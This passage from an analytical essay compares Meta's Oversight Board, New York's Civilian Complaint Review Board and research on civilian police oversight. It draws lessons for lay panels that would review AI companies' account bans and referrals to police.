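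Meta, rather than the Board, initiated the biggest recent changes to its moderation. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. The Board later complained that Meta had made the changes hastily and without following its usual procedure. Meta asked the Board for advice on Community Notes, the user-written comments that replaced fact-checkers, but only about extending them to other countries. In 2026 Meta announced that it would rely more on AI and less on outside moderators. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board welcomed the potential benefits and called for independent oversight of the transition.

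An adoption rate covers only what the Board recommended, so it misses changes Meta makes on its own. Meta could adopt every one of 300 recommendations and still reverse much of its policy in a single announcement. A right to be consulted before an AI company changes its rules on bans and referrals could therefore matter more to a lay panel than a high adoption rate.

### Who pays for the Board

Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has committed when it dislikes a ruling. Members serve fixed terms. Meta chose many of the first members, and the Board now recruits its own. On paper, these protections are far stronger than those DeepMind's reviewers had.

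Meta is the trust's only contributor, though, and the trust cannot make it pay more in future. In 2024 Meta pledged at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Tolomia's *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (2026). In April 2026 Platformer reported in *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, had signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs.

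On 28 May, co-chair Paolo Carozza announced a reprieve for the Board in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, writing that Meta had committed enough money to keep it running through 2028. He did not disclose the amount, and Tolomia reported that part of the 2028 money had not yet reached the trust.

The Board was working on its first accounts case throughout this period, and it upheld Meta's ban a week after the funding announcement. The threats against the journalist were serious and the decision criticises Meta at length, so nothing suggests that money affected the result. But Meta was deciding the Board's budget, had chosen the case, and would later decide whether the Board got lasting power over accounts, which could make even an honest reviewer uncomfortable.

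Income from other companies would make the Board less dependent on Meta, but none has publicly shown interest, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. Yoshino approached his own contacts at other companies and had "one door slammed in our face after another". He thinks they saw the Board as controlled by Meta, worried about confidentiality and did not want to give a competitor the credit. They could also read the Board's published opinions for free.

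Meta may be an obstacle too. The news story *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that it was unclear whether Meta would let the Board, which had spent five years learning how Meta's moderation works, advise companies that Meta now competes with. No AI company has invited the Board in, so it has had to study their products from outside. For its July 2026 report on political speech, the Board prompted ten AI models, which needs no one's permission but reveals nothing about how the companies treat their users.

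Twitter's Trust and Safety Council had far less protection than the Board, which Meta can underfund over several years but could not close abruptly. Twitter set up the council in 2016 as a group of outside organisations and individuals whose advice the company had no duty to follow. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he announced a new and diverse content moderation council. In December he dissolved the old one (Carozza and Nossel, 2025, *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*). Members learned of it by email shortly before a scheduled meeting.

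### The proposal to copy the Board at AI companies

In July 2026, Yoshino and Lemos made the most detailed case for copying the Oversight Board. They want AI companies to set up independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. The company could not take back the funding, and members would serve fixed, staggered terms and could be removed only for cause. They would come from all over the world and apply standards that the company could not change for its own convenience. Some rulings would be binding and others advisory, and the company would have to respond publicly to both.

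They use these conditions to criticise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body whose appointees now hold a majority on the company's board of directors. Its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve for only a year, and shareholders have little-understood powers to override it. Suzanne Nossel, another Oversight Board member, has objected that the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for its Claude models has no enforcement mechanism and doesn't recognise users' rights.

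Another member, Nossel (2026), followed in September with *Tying Tech to the Mast*, which drew on her time on the Board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. On 1 October, the Oversight Board published *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to the people building AI. According to Sina Finance (2026), the Board insisted that any oversight body must have a diverse membership, not work in isolation and be independent of the companies it oversees.

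These members have a stake in the answer because the Board wants work beyond Meta, but they are franker than most advocates. The founding member who wrote for Just Security lists dependence on one funder as a vulnerability and proposes a fund that the whole industry would pay into. Yoshino says that if the Board were starting today, several companies should pay for it.

Yoshino and Lemos's conditions surprisingly omit a right to demand documents. The conditions cover transparency about what the overseers decide and how the company responds, but the failure in 2021 was that Facebook gave the Board incomplete information. Yoshino acknowledges that members see Meta only through a "keyhole", and argues that this is still more than anyone else outside the company sees. That is true, but a body that publishes confident rulings based on partial information can also mislead the public.

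Kevin Frazier and Klonick pressed Yoshino on critics' worry that a private board simply makes a powerful company look accountable and helps it avoid regulation. Yoshino replied that he had seen no evidence of this, and that the Board had not slowed the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. His reply is fair but limited. Nobody has produced an example of a law that the Board prevented, but it is hard to know what lawmakers would have done without it.

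Frazier also doubted that any group would have the expertise and time to judge AI companies' larger decisions, such as whether to release an agent that could replace thousands of workers. This objection is weaker for misuse files, because deciding whether to ban someone for violent messages is much closer to the Board's ordinary work than deciding whether to release a model.

Klonick doubted that companies would have a motive to create such boards. She said other platforms had considered their own but decided against them because their reputations were not collapsing as Facebook's was in 2018. Yoshino agreed, and predicted that AI companies would not act until they had a comparable crisis. He said this in August 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the breach of Hugging Face, but before Australia learned about the Medicare portal.

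The cost may also deter companies. The Board had issued a little over 200 decisions by July 2026, or about 36 a year since its first in January 2021. At $30 million a year, that would be more than $800,000 per decision, although the money also pays for recommendations, research and public consultation. A small lay panel could cost much less because it would not need 20 eminent members from around the world or a legal opinion on each file.

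The Board's main power, making binding rulings on individual cases, would suit some AI decisions better than others. Meta can restore or delete a post at any time, so a ruling is useful even months later. An AI company could likewise reopen a banned account, but it could not undo a referral that had already sent police to somebody's house. An order to make a referral might also come too late if it took four and a half months, as the Board's decision on the disabled Instagram account did. The criteria for referrals therefore matter more than rulings on individual ones, and the Board can only recommend changes to rules of that kind.

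## New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board

New York City's Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB) examines complaints about police officers. It can demand records and question officers, but it can only recommend a punishment, and the police commissioner decides whether to impose it. Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, can overrule the company on a single post but cannot make Meta hand over records.

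The board is the largest police oversight body in the United States. It has more than 200 staff and received 5,621 complaints in 2025, according to a CCRB press release (2026). It began in 1953 as a committee of police officers, and the city made it independent in 1993. *The NYPD Has Final Say on Civilian Oversight* (French, 2026) recounts how drunken off-duty officers rioted at city hall in 1992 over the plan to make it independent.

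### From a complaint to a punishment

The board has 15 members. The mayor appoints five, the city council appoints five, and the public advocate, an elected watchdog over city government, appoints one. The police commissioner picks three, whom the mayor formally appoints, and the mayor and the council speaker jointly choose the chair. Only the commissioner's three picks may have worked in law enforcement. Members serve renewable three-year terms, and the city pays them per session.

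A case in the CCRB's *Annual Report 2025* shows how the work is divided. A man was filming inside a police station and refused to stop. Officers dragged him out, and one of them kicked him. After a complaint, a civilian investigator employed by the board interviews the complainant, the witnesses and the officers, and collects video and police documents. In this case, the officer told investigators he did not recall kicking anyone, even after they played him the footage.

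The investigator then writes a report recommending a finding on each allegation, and the case goes to a panel of three board members. Normally the panel has one member appointed by the mayor, one by the council, and one chosen by the police commissioner. They receive the files a month before they meet, and they decide by majority vote whether misconduct more likely than not occurred. In this case the board found that the officer had kicked the man and misled its investigators.

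The panel next works out a penalty from the police department's guidelines, which give each kind of misconduct a value in days. A value below one day means training. One to five days means "command discipline A", which ranges from a warning to the loss of five vacation days, and six to ten days means the harsher "command discipline B". For 11 days or more, the board recommends formal charges.

If the board recommends anything short of charges, lawyers in the police department review the file and the commissioner decides. If it recommends charges, the board's own lawyers usually prosecute the officer in a trial at police headquarters, where the judge is a senior official of the department. The commissioner can change the verdict or the penalty, and can also take a case away from the board's lawyers. Edward Caban did this to keep 54 cases from trial, according to Truthout's *NYC police commissioner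 prevented 54 cops' misconduct cases from going to trial*.

### Getting the footage

The city charter requires the police to give the board the records it needs and requires officers to answer its questions. The board can also issue subpoenas. Neither DeepMind's reviewers nor Meta's board had legal powers like these. The powers work reasonably well, and in 2025 New York's board obtained body-camera footage in 93% of its full investigations. Without video, it often cannot choose between the officer's and the complainant's accounts of what somebody said.

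But investigators have to request each recording from the department they are investigating. The police have agreed to supply unredacted footage within 10 days and redacted footage within 25, but there is no agreed deadline for other records. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit on the Timeliness of Civilian Complaint Review Board's Investigations*, published in December 2025, found that the police met 69% of evidence requests within 30 days and took more than 90 days to meet 8%.

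A long delay can prevent discipline, because state law generally requires it to begin within 18 months of the incident. The police took 18 months to hand over footage of officers killing Kawaski Trawick, which limited the charges the board could bring. Arva Rice, then the board's interim chair, criticised the department for the delay, and French writes that Mayor Eric Adams reportedly asked her to resign.

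The council passed a bill to give investigators automatic access to the footage. Adams vetoed it on 31 December 2025, his last day in office, and the new council did not revive it. Mac Muir, a former investigator, says that without such access the board "cannot be a real, functioning oversight entity". That overstates the problem, given the 93%, but he is right that whoever holds the records controls the pace of an investigation. At an AI company, the equivalent of automatic access would be a login to the system where staff record flagged accounts, so that a panel would not have to ask for each file.

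The board also sees only part of the misconduct in the department. In *Report to the Court on Police Misconduct and Discipline*, a study that a federal judge requested, Yates (2024) noted that the board handles a small minority of the reviews of police conduct. Since January 2024 the board has also closed some lesser complaints without investigating them, such as those about an officer refusing to give a name, because it lacks staff. In the fiscal year ending June 2025 it closed 1,479 complaints this way, more than a quarter of the total.

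### Why concurrence rose from 26% to 86%

The board measures its success by a concurrence rate, the share of cases in which the police commissioner imposes at least the discipline the board recommended. From 2024 to 2025, the rate rose from 26% to 86% for cases short of charges, and from 30% to 84% with charges included.

The cause was a change in how the police treated the 18-month deadline. From February 2023 the department generally refused to consider cases that reached it with fewer than 60 days left. In 2024 it closed 890 cases as too near the deadline, including some that the board had finished with more than 60 days left. Jessica Tisch, who became commissioner in November 2024, dropped the policy on 1 March 2025.

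The comptroller's auditors examined 1,929 recommendations short of charges from January 2024 to May 2025. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows how often each commissioner agreed with the board in cases the department had reviewed.

| Commissioner | Cases | Closed without review | Accepted | Accepted, of all cases | Accepted, of cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
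| Edward Caban | 721 | 538 | 165 | 22.9% | 90% |
| Thomas Donlon (acting) | 302 | 283 | 19 | 6.3% | 100% |
| Jessica Tisch | 906 | 172 | 705 | 77.8% | 96% |
| All three | 1,929 | 993 | 889 | 46.1% | 95% |

The police rarely disagreed with the board about cases they reviewed, imposing less discipline than it recommended, or none, in 47 of 936. But they closed other cases without reviewing them. The department wanted the auditors to leave these cases out, which would have put its acceptance rate at about 95%. The auditors refused because closing cases unreviewed was the department's own policy. Both rates are correct, but only the auditors' lower one shows how often the board's work led to the discipline it wanted.

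Even a high concurrence rate is weak evidence of influence. The board bases its recommended penalties on the police department's own guidelines and departed from them in only nine cases in 2025. The two sides can also agree on command discipline A when the officer gets only a warning.

The share of officers who received any discipline is better evidence. In cases short of charges, it rose from 27% to 86%. As a result, hundreds of officers who would have gone undisciplined under the old policy were trained, warned or docked vacation days. The board's findings made that possible, but most of its findings in 2024 had led to no discipline.

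Between those two years, a commissioner dropped a policy that another commissioner could bring back. No law changed, and the board gained no new powers. An AI company's lay panel would be equally vulnerable if it could only advise. A new chief executive could start ignoring it without abolishing it, so one good year would be weak evidence that the next would be good too.

The charter requires the commissioner to explain in writing any penalty milder than the board recommended. But the Legal Aid Society found that in 2022 Commissioner Keechant Sewell let the deadline pass in hundreds of cases without a publicly available explanation. An AI company would find it harder to evade a rule under which a panel's recommendation takes effect unless the company rejects it in writing by a fixed date.

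The department also controls the information about what happened to the officers. It told the board that it had disciplined officers in 909 of the cases the auditors examined. By the auditors' count, it had not reported the penalty in 325 of those cases as of late December 2025. The police say they have reported nearly all of the penalties.

### The board's own slowness

The police had reason to object to late cases. The board aims to finish investigations that find misconduct in 480 days on average, which leaves the police about two months before the deadline. It met that target, but 62% of these cases took longer than 480 days.

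Much of the delay came after the investigators had finished. Completed cases waited an average of 5.1 months before the board assigned them to a panel. Between August 2024 and December 2025 the board had only 11 to 14 of its 15 members, because the politicians responsible for filling the empty seats had not done so. One council seat had been vacant for more than two years. For most of 2024, three panels a month voted on the cases with findings of misconduct. In months when only three met, they got through 154 to 184 cases, or 50 to 60 each. On 2 December 2025, 1,255 cases were waiting.

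The investigators were also overloaded. Complaints rose by 68% between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, while the number of staff the city authorised rose by 21%. The auditors calculated that the board took 185 days on average to request and collect evidence from the police. The board objected that the figure includes requests for officers' employment histories, which it makes last so that the histories are up to date.

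Still, the board's slowness did not force the police to throw cases out. In 2025 the board found misconduct by 1,757 officers, 1,109 of them in cases it closed less than 60 days before the deadline. The police acted on most of its recommendations, even though the office that reviews the board's cases had 43 staff in fiscal year 2025, down from 51 the year before.

The 5.1-month figure is the most worrying one in the audit for a lay panel at an AI company. Part-time members were the bottleneck in a system with more than 200 full-time staff, and complainants had to wait. A panel that had to vote on every file before the company acted would probably cause a similar backlog.

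### What the members add to the staff's work

Investigators gather the evidence and recommend the findings, so it is fair to ask what the board's 15 part-time members contribute. The Police Benevolent Association (PBA), the union for rank-and-file officers, thinks they contribute very little. Its *2025 Annual Report on CCRB* counts 10,279 staff recommendations in 2025, of which the board overturned 486, or 5%, and concludes that members exercise "little to no independent judgment" and act in step with activist investigators.

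The union represents the officers under investigation and wants the public to distrust the board, but its numbers come from the board, and its own table undercuts its conclusion. The board reversed investigators on 474 (18%) of the 2,642 allegations where they recommended a finding of misconduct, and on 12 (0.2%) of the 7,637 where they recommended no such finding. So 474 of the 486 reversals favoured officers.

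The figures cover only officers of the lowest rank. They also have more than one innocent explanation. Members may agree with staff 95% of the time because the staff are usually right, especially when video settles what happened. They may reverse mainly findings of misconduct because they check those more closely, since such findings can damage a career. The lopsided reversals don't prove that the staff are fair to officers either. If investigators were biased against officers, a board that corrected 18% of their findings could still leave many unfair ones in place.

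The result also depends on who sits on the panel. The local news site Hell Gate obtained the votes of a panel that met on 31 March 2025. The panel reversed 91 of 190 staff findings of misconduct, or 48%, compared with a usual rate of around 10% (*This Eric Adams Appointee and NY Post Veteran Is Upending Police Oversight*). The same three members met again in May and reversed 40% of 146 findings (*Eric Adams Appointee and NY Post Veteran Can't Stop, Won't Stop*).

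Joseph Fox, a 37-year police veteran chosen by the department, and Pat Smith, a former New York Post journalist appointed by Adams, formed the majority on both panels. In May, Smith, the member with no police background, voted most often to reverse the staff. A lay member is not necessarily more sympathetic to complainants than a professional is.

In March the panel reversed 40 findings because it thought the evidence was too weak, and 47 because it decided the officers had acted within police rules. Juries weigh evidence without legal training, but whether a search was within the rules is a legal question, and a trained investigator usually knows more about that than a journalist does. The panel may have been right and the staff too harsh, but then the panels that upheld 90% of such findings were too harsh as well. Either way, similar complaints got different results depending on which three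 members read them.

Board members also sometimes find misconduct where staff investigators found none. In March 2024 police shot and killed Win Rozario, a 19-year-old in a mental health crisis, at his home in Queens. Investigators judged that the officers had acted within police rules on all 16 allegations. The board overruled them on eight, including the shooting, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *NYPD watchdog says officers shouldn't have shot Queens teen*. The vote on the shooting was 9 to 3, according to a Daily News story on the website of the NYC PBA, and dismissal is the only penalty for misconduct in the use of deadly force.

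Outsiders might be expected to add something in a case like this, because people can watch the same video and disagree about how much danger justifies shooting a teenager. No trial has yet tested the board's judgement. One of the two officers retired before a trial, and the police did not tell the board that he had filed his papers, according to *Mayor Mamdani orders review of NYPD use of force policies* (Warren, 2026). As of October 2026 the other officer had no trial date.

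### The charge of bias

The union's president, Patrick Hendry, said in the NYC PBA's *In unprecedented move, CCRB overrules its own investigators* (2025) that the board "rubber-stamps" its staff's findings in almost every other case but discarded them in this one because they did not suit it. The charge would be serious if the board departed from its staff only to punish officers, but the union's own figures show the opposite pattern. The NYC PBA's *Mayor Adams names Pat Smith interim CCRB chairman* (2025) also praises Smith as one of the few members who review cases fairly and independently. The union seems to equate independence with reversing findings against officers.

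Its complaints about the staff are more specific. It says it exposed investigators who had posted anti-police statements online, and it wants better vetting, and better training in police tactics. It also objects that allegations the board found to be false stay on an officer's public record. These points are reasonable to raise, and an AI company's employees could raise similar ones about a lay panel whose members had campaigned against the company.

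The board's spokesperson defended the Rozario decision by saying that the board had rigorously reviewed the evidence, according to *NYPD oversight board charges 2 officers in fatal Queens shooting*. John Siegal, a mayoral appointee to the board, answered more sharply at a meeting in March 2025. He said the same people who thought the board upheld too many complaints were now objecting that too many were unfounded, so the board was "getting kicked in both directions".

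Others want to reduce the members' role or change who votes. Andrew Case, a lawyer who used to work for the board, would skip the panel vote whenever the investigator and the supervising lawyer agree that there was misconduct, according to Hell Gate's *CCRB Members Caught Burying Police Misconduct Cases Won't Defend Their Actions*. He would also stop putting a member chosen by the police on every panel, as the federal monitor of the department's stop-and-frisk searches has recommended. Skipping the vote would shorten the queue but remove the check on staff who are too hard on officers. A panel could keep that check by reading a random sample of the agreed cases along with every disputed one.

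The chair is the member most exposed to pressure. Rice's successor, the Staten Island dentist Mohammad Khalid, resigned in November 2025 after the union campaigned against him and accused him of bias. He had called for the board to have the final say on discipline. As of December 2025 the board had not had a permanent chair since 2022, and the mayor alone chooses an interim one. In July 2026 Mayor Zohran Mamdani named Jennifer Jones Austin, a lawyer who runs an anti-poverty organisation, to lead the board (Kim and Max, 2026, *Mayor Mamdani taps veteran Black leader to head NYPD watchdog*).

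### Lieutenant Rivera and the final say

In 2019 Lieutenant Jonathan Rivera shot and killed Allan Feliz during a Bronx traffic stop that began because an officer thought Feliz was not wearing a seatbelt. The state attorney general did not prosecute. French reports that the police department then held the case for two years, past the 18-month deadline. The board's lawyers therefore had to prove that Rivera had broken state law, not just police rules.

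In 2025 the department's own trial judge found Rivera guilty and recommended that Commissioner Tisch fire him. Tisch overturned the verdict because the attorney general had declined to bring charges. LatinoJustice, a civil rights group, argues in a lawsuit that she applied the wrong standard of proof. A decision not to prosecute is a poor reason to reject a disciplinary verdict, because a criminal conviction requires much stronger evidence than discipline does.

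Tisch was also commissioner when concurrence reached 86%. That figure excludes cases with charges, and a killing has the same weight as a rude remark in the overall rate of 84%. The auditors found that the police served charges in 541 of the 627 cases where the board sought them, but 461 of those were still undecided. Of the 64 officers who accepted discipline in a plea deal, 59 received only training or command discipline. Daniel Pantaleo, fired over the death of Eric Garner, is the only officer the police have ever dismissed after the board prosecuted him.

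As a candidate in 2025, Mamdani said that the board's recommendations should be final. A police union spokesperson predicted the "end of policing in this city". After winning, Mamdani asked Tisch to stay, and the New York Times reported that she had made keeping the final say a condition. He then said only that the recommendations "should be taken seriously". David Jones, head of an anti-poverty charity, criticised him in a June 2026 column, *Mayor Takes Troubling Turn on Police Oversight, Reform*. In October, after the retirement in the Rozario case, the mayor announced a system for flagging such retirements and $2.6 million more for the police inspector general (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Directs First Comprehensive Review of NYPD Use of Force*, 2026). The package does not give the board the final say, which would require changes to state law and the city charter.

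The case for moving the final decision on discipline from the commissioner to the board is that the head of an organisation has reasons to protect its staff and reputation, and that results shouldn't depend on who holds the job. The case against is that a commissioner who answers for about 30,000 officers needs authority over them, and that the board's panels are inconsistent. If the 31 March panel's vote had been binding, it would have ended 91 findings of misconduct, just as Tisch ended the one against Rivera.

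Giving the board the final say would also shift less power than it appears to. The mayor appoints eight of the 15 members, five directly and the commissioner's three formally, and ProPublica has described the board as effectively under the mayor's control for this reason. Unless the city also changed who chooses the members, the decision would pass from a commissioner the mayor appointed to a board with a majority the mayor appoints.

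## Whether civilian review changes police conduct: US studies and British scrutiny panels

New York's rising concurrence rate is weak evidence that oversight makes officers behave better, because nobody knows how they would have behaved without a board. Studies comparing American cities with and without civilian oversight have conflicting results, and the most careful one found no clear effect.

### Four comparisons of American cities

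More than 160 American jurisdictions had some form of civilian oversight by 2021, up from about 100 in 2001, according to *Civilian Oversight* (2021), a research review by the think tank Council on Criminal Justice. In a study of 97 oversight bodies, about 40% mainly checked investigations the police had already finished, 35% ran their own investigations, and 25% audited broad patterns.

Two of the four main studies report benefits. *Social Accountability and Institutional Change* (Ali and Pirog, 2019) looked at racial disparities, and *Examining the Accountability-Performance Link* (Ali and Nicholson-Crotty, 2020) looked at violent crime and killings of police officers. *The Effect of Civilian Oversight on Police Organizational Performance* (Kim, 2022) and a chapter of *The Democratic Deficit in American Policing*, a Duke University dissertation (Krishnamurthy, 2023), are much less encouraging.

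| Study | Sample | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and Pirog | 80 jurisdictions with oversight bodies | Survey of the bodies' powers, set against police outcomes | Smaller racial disparities in disorderly conduct arrests and police killings, depending on the body's powers |
| Ali and Nicholson-Crotty | 217 cities of over 100,000 people, 1981–2015 | Statistical model following cities over time | Broad powers: less violent crime and fewer officers killed. Narrow powers: more violent crime |
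| Kim | US police agencies in federal survey and crime data | Matched agencies with and without oversight | Share of crimes solved 2.71 percentage points lower with oversight; no significant difference in arrests, crime, deadly force or officers killed |
| Krishnamurthy | 242 cities of over 100,000 people, 1980–2020 | Matched cities, before and after a board began | No detectable effect on police killings, low-level arrests or murders solved |

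Krishnamurthy's design is the strongest of the four. He matched each city that created a board with up to 20 others that had the same history of oversight over the previous five years but did not create one. He gave more weight to the cities most similar in population, demographics, police budget and number of officers. Then he compared how policing changed in the two groups over the next five years. If killings fell by the same amount in both, the board probably wasn't the cause.

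In four of the five years after a board began, police killings were slightly higher than the comparison predicted, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Arrests for minor offences such as loitering and drunkenness fell by about 160 per city a year, or 9%, which could also be chance. The only statistically significant change was in minor arrests of Black residents, which fell by nearly 120 per 100,000 people in the first year and then returned to their earlier level.

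A finding of no detectable effect doesn't rule out a modest one. The cities in the sample averaged 1.39 police killings a year. A board that prevented one killing in ten would save about one life every seven years in an average city, and a study could easily miss that. Across all 242 cities, such boards would save about 34 lives a year. Krishnamurthy argues that killings are common enough for his method to detect a change, which is true of a large change but doubtful for a modest one.

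### Why the studies disagree

The boards in these studies have very different powers. *Management of Police Misconduct Investigations* (Ba, Kaplan and colleagues, 2023) found that 69 of the 100 largest American police agencies had a civilian body that handled complaints. Of those 69 bodies, 46 could investigate independently, 42 could issue subpoenas and five could punish an officer. In Krishnamurthy's sample, 89.5% of boards had no power to discipline, so his finding is mostly about boards that cannot punish officers. St. Louis created a board after a police officer killed Michael Brown in nearby Ferguson in 2014. The city's police then shot 53 people over about six years, 27 of them fatally, and the board reviewed none of the shootings.

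Krishnamurthy thinks this weakness explains his result. He may be right, but he cannot test the idea because too few boards have strong powers. Ali and colleagues found in both their studies that bodies with wider authority did more good, which fits his explanation. But the Council on Criminal Justice points out that neither study accounted for other changes over the same years, such as separate police reforms. Cities that give their boards real powers may also be reforming their police in other ways.

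The claim that narrow oversight causes more violent crime is especially hard to believe, because a committee with little power over the police would have to lead people to commit more robberies. It seems at least as likely that cities with rising crime were reluctant to restrain their police and settled for weak boards.

Officials have nevertheless begun to treat the favourable results as settled. The *2026 Accountability Draft Report Section Outline*, prepared for California's Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory Board, states without qualification that all civilian oversight agencies reduce racial disparities where officers have a lot of discretion. Krishnamurthy, however, found no lasting change in minor arrests, the obvious example of such discretion.

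The four studies also measure different things, and none measures misconduct directly. Killings are the most serious outcome but are rare. Arrests can fall because officers have stopped harassing people or because they have stopped working. Krishnamurthy therefore also measured the share of murders solved, which would probably fall if officers were merely doing less. Kim found that agencies with oversight solved a smaller share of crimes, as one would expect if officers were holding back, but the agencies he compared may already have differed in ways his data did not capture.

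Complaint counts alone cannot show whether civilian review changes police conduct, because people may complain more to a board they trust even while officers behave better. The share of complaints that investigators uphold is just as ambiguous, and the evidence on it conflicts. The Council on Criminal Justice cites an early study that found agencies with outside oversight were less likely to uphold complaints, and a later study of eight cities that found the odds of upholding them were 78% higher where civilians had an independent role.

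Finally, cities don't adopt oversight at random. In a survey of 97 oversight bodies, nearly eight in ten said their city had created them in response to a local crisis over excessive force or racially biased policing. Suppose a city that averages one or two police killings a year has five in a single year, and the public outcry leads to a new board. The following year will probably have fewer killings even if the board does nothing, because five was unusual. Comparing the two years would make the board look responsible for the drop.

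The bias can also go the other way. If a scandal reveals a police force that is getting worse, a board that slows the decline may appear to have no effect. Krishnamurthy matches cities on size, wealth and population, but a city that has just had a scandal still differs from one that has not. If an AI company set up a lay panel after a disaster, the panel's effect would be similarly hard to judge, because the company would probably be changing its detection software and referral criteria at the same time.

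### Complaints assigned to investigators in Chicago

Comparing officers within one city avoids many of these difficulties. Jordan and Kim (2025), in *Strengthening police oversight*, studied how Chicago handled civilian complaints against its officers. (This is a different Kim from the one above.) The city assigned complaints to supervising investigators almost at random, and some supervisors were much more likely than others to obtain the sworn statement that allowed a full investigation. Two officers facing similar complaints could therefore get very different scrutiny by chance.

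Officers whose complaints went to more active supervisors received fewer new complaints over the first three months of the investigation. Supervisors were assigned by chance, so the difference can't be explained by worse officers being sent to one kind of supervisor. This is the best US evidence that outside scrutiny changes how officers behave.

The study's supervisors were professional investigators, and it compares more investigation with less, so it doesn't show what a part-time panel of residents would add. Three months is also a short time. Officers under investigation may avoid the public for a while, although the arrest figures suggest they didn't at first. Officers with more active supervisors made more arrests before a policing scandal in the city, but the effect reversed afterwards. Jordan and Kim conclude that watchdogs can improve officers' behaviour in ordinary times but may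 backfire when scrutiny is already intense.

This is a reason for an AI company to start a panel before a crisis. After an event like the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the company's reviewers might refer almost everyone to the police to protect themselves if they knew outsiders would read their files.

The Chicago study also suggests how a company could measure a panel's influence. The company could tell a randomly chosen half of its reviewers that outsiders may read any of their files, and leave the other half under the old system. After six months, specialists could judge a sample of decisions from both groups without knowing which group each came from. Any difference would be good evidence of what the panel had changed. The company would have to run this test before the panel became part of everyone's routine.

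### Being listened to and being trusted

In the survey of 97 oversight bodies, 78% said that police executives listen carefully to their recommendations, but only 46% believed that police leaders frequently carry them out. The respondents want to believe their work is useful, so the true figures could be lower. The 46% is also closer to a measure of how often police adopt recommendations than of how much the bodies influence them.

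The survey does not record what happens to individual members, but the Council on Criminal Justice's review describes boards that lose credibility because their members gradually adopt the police's point of view after working with them. It also describes boards that become too hostile to be objective.

A common argument for oversight is that it makes the public trust the police more. *Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy?* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,503 American adults in 2024. Each participant read about a fictional Officer Jones, who had sworn at someone, used a taser or fired a gun while serving an arrest warrant, and whose police chief then found his conduct appropriate or inappropriate. Two-thirds of the participants also read that a civilian review board had investigated and either agreed or disagreed with the chief.

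On average, adding a board did not change how fair participants thought the investigation was. Only those who strongly disliked the police found the process fairer with a board. When the board agreed with the chief, trust in the chief's future decisions did not rise significantly. When the two disagreed, it fell by 0.35 to 0.41 points on a five-point scale, depending on which of them had found misconduct.

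Disagreement between the board and the chief also reduced trust in the board, though by less when the board was the harsher of the two. People mostly sided with whoever had reached the verdict they preferred. When the board found misconduct and the chief did not, 69% of Democrats agreed with the board and 61% of Republicans agreed with the chief.

Schiff and colleagues conclude that review boards do more harm than good if the aim is to strengthen trust in the police. Their experiment used a short invented story, though, and only 12% of the participants said their own community had a board. Trust is also a flawed measure of success, because a panel that never disagreed with anyone would do no damage to trust but would be useless. If a chief wrongly clears an officer and the board exposes the mistake, people ought to trust the chief less.

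The experiment is more informative about motives. Police chiefs gain little when a board agrees with them and lose a lot when it doesn't, and the same is probably true of AI company managers. They have a reason to choose agreeable members, send them easy cases and keep disagreements private. This is a reason to guarantee, before any disagreement arises, that a panel can publish its dissents.

A board's powers may also affect whether the public helps it. Krishnamurthy presented 1,537 Chicago residents with different designs for a police board. People were more willing to report misconduct and attend meetings when the board could discipline officers and voters elected its members, and the effect was strongest in heavily policed neighbourhoods. The study measured stated intentions rather than actual complaints, but it suggests that a panel relying on users to bring it cases would hear from more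 of them if it could act on their complaints.

### Misleading labels in the files

Several American cities publish data on complaints against police, and Ba and colleagues checked how well some of that data described what people had alleged. They followed complaints made in New York, Chicago and Philadelphia between 2015 and 2020. The abstract of their 2023 draft mentions over 25,000 allegations, but its totals for the three cities add up to about 119,700.

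In Philadelphia, the police let researchers read investigators' memos that the public cannot see. In the public data, the police had labelled 35% of all allegations "departmental violations", a term that suggests paperwork problems. The researchers read almost every available memo from 2017 and reclassified these allegations by the conduct alleged. Of the reclassified allegations, 36% concerned constitutional violations, such as improper stops, searches and arrests, and another 18% concerned property, including theft. Investigators upheld only 4% of the constitutional allegations, but 74% of allegations that officers had failed to do something they should have done.

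The labels were also inconsistent. An allegation of violence could appear as criminal assault, physical abuse or a departmental violation, and the researchers found no clear rule for choosing between them. In one case, investigators and the department's disciplinary board concluded that an officer had deliberately hit an unarmed man with an unmarked police car, knocking him off his bicycle and injuring him. The officer pleaded guilty to a "motor vehicle violation" and received a reprimand, so neither the label nor the penalty showed that he had used violence.

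Philadelphia also had a separate channel, called "Internals", for complaints that mostly came from police staff or their families, and none of these appeared in the public data. Serious allegations, such as domestic violence, sexual misconduct and other crimes, made up 38% of internal complaints, compared with 17% of ordinary ones. Investigators upheld 58% of the internal complaints and 16% of the others. So the police took the internal complaints more seriously, but anyone who relied on the public records would have missed many of the worst cases.

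An AI company's records could mislead a lay panel in the same way without anyone intending it. A reviewer in a hurry might file a threat against a named person under "policy violation, other". If the panel sampled only files labelled "violence", it would never see that one. To catch such errors, the panel could read a random sample of files from all the labels, assign its own labels before seeing the company's, and compare the two. Lay members could do this well because the skill it takes is careful reading. They would also need a list of every channel for complaints and flags, including those for staff.

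Ba and colleagues then showed residents of the three cities real figures on how often complaints succeed and lead to punishment. In New York, this lowered trust in the police by 0.13 points on a four-point scale. Detailed accounts of how investigators had handled particular complaints left people with a relatively better impression. This finding is provisional because the paper is an unfinished draft with some survey results left blank. Even so, it suggests a risk in OpenAI's plan to publish anonymised examples, because a few well-told cases may reassure readers more than the totals would.

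### Opening New York's disciplinary files

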